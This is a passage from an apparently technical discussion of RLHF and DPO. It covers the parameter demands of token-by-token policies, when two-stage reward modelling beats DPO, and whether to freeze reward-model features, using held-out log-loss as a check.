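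A language model often needs more parameters to produce good responses than a reward model needs to score them, because the language model writes one token at a time. Suppose each response is two symbols, each 0 or 1, and π₀ makes all four responses equally likely. The response 11 has a reward of 1 and the others have 0, so one weight describes the reward. At η = 1, the best penalized policy picks 1 as its first symbol with probability 65%, and after a 1 it picks another 1 with probability 73%. The policy needs both numbers because the probability of the first symbol depends on the rewards of the responses that start with it. If the rewarded response has ten symbols, the policy needs ten such numbers.

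Dong and colleagues show that writing token by token adds no approximation error if the features can identify every partial response. Features that meet this strong condition leave many parameters to estimate from votes. A policy can reduce the number of free parameters by building in the relation between its choices, but someone has to know or learn that relation.

The comparison changes when the reward class or the policy class is too small. If the reward features omit something annotators care about, more data won't remove the reward model's approximation error, and DPO with a richer policy can do better once there are enough votes. If the reward features are right but the policy is too simple, the two-stage method is usually safer. It first learns the correct reward, then looks for the available policy with the highest penalized reward. DPO finds the policy whose implied rewards best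 match the votes on the compared pairs, which may be a different policy.

Cycles in the pooled votes affect both methods, since DPO also assigns each response a single implied reward.

### Should developers freeze the features?

The theory of the earlier sections applies directly when the features are frozen, apart from approximation error, but only parts of it hold when they are trained. Comparisons still cannot determine rewards that depend only on the prompt, near-ties still take many votes to rank, and poorly covered responses still get unreliable scores. However, the d/n rate no longer follows from the size of the last layer.

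The rate is better justified when training changes the weights only slightly. The reward is then approximately linear in all the network's weights, and its derivatives with respect to them act as fixed features. There may be billions of these features, so a useful bound would need a fast-decaying spectrum. Zolnouri and Cayci use the same approximation for networks that model the environment, and they list it as a limitation. Fine-tuning that substantially improves the features probably moves the weights too far for the approximation to hold.

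Developers can recover the fixed-feature guarantee by splitting the comparisons. With 100,000 comparisons, they could train the whole network on 67,000, freeze every layer but the last, and refit the last layer on the other 33,000. The features don't depend on the second set of comparisons, so for 2048 features the estimation error is again about 0.5. However, each stage uses only part of the data, and the guarantee covers the distance to the best reward those features allow, not to the true reward.

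Held-out log-loss can show whether frozen features are good enough. In large samples, estimation error adds about d/(2n) to the log-loss of a model with d frozen features fitted to n comparisons, which is about 0.01 for 2048 features and 100,000 comparisons. More comparisons can lower the loss by at most roughly that amount. If training the whole network lowers the loss by more, the network does better than the frozen features could with unlimited comparisons. If it lowers the loss by less, the frozen model could do as well with more comparisons, and a ridge penalty might close part of the gap without new data.
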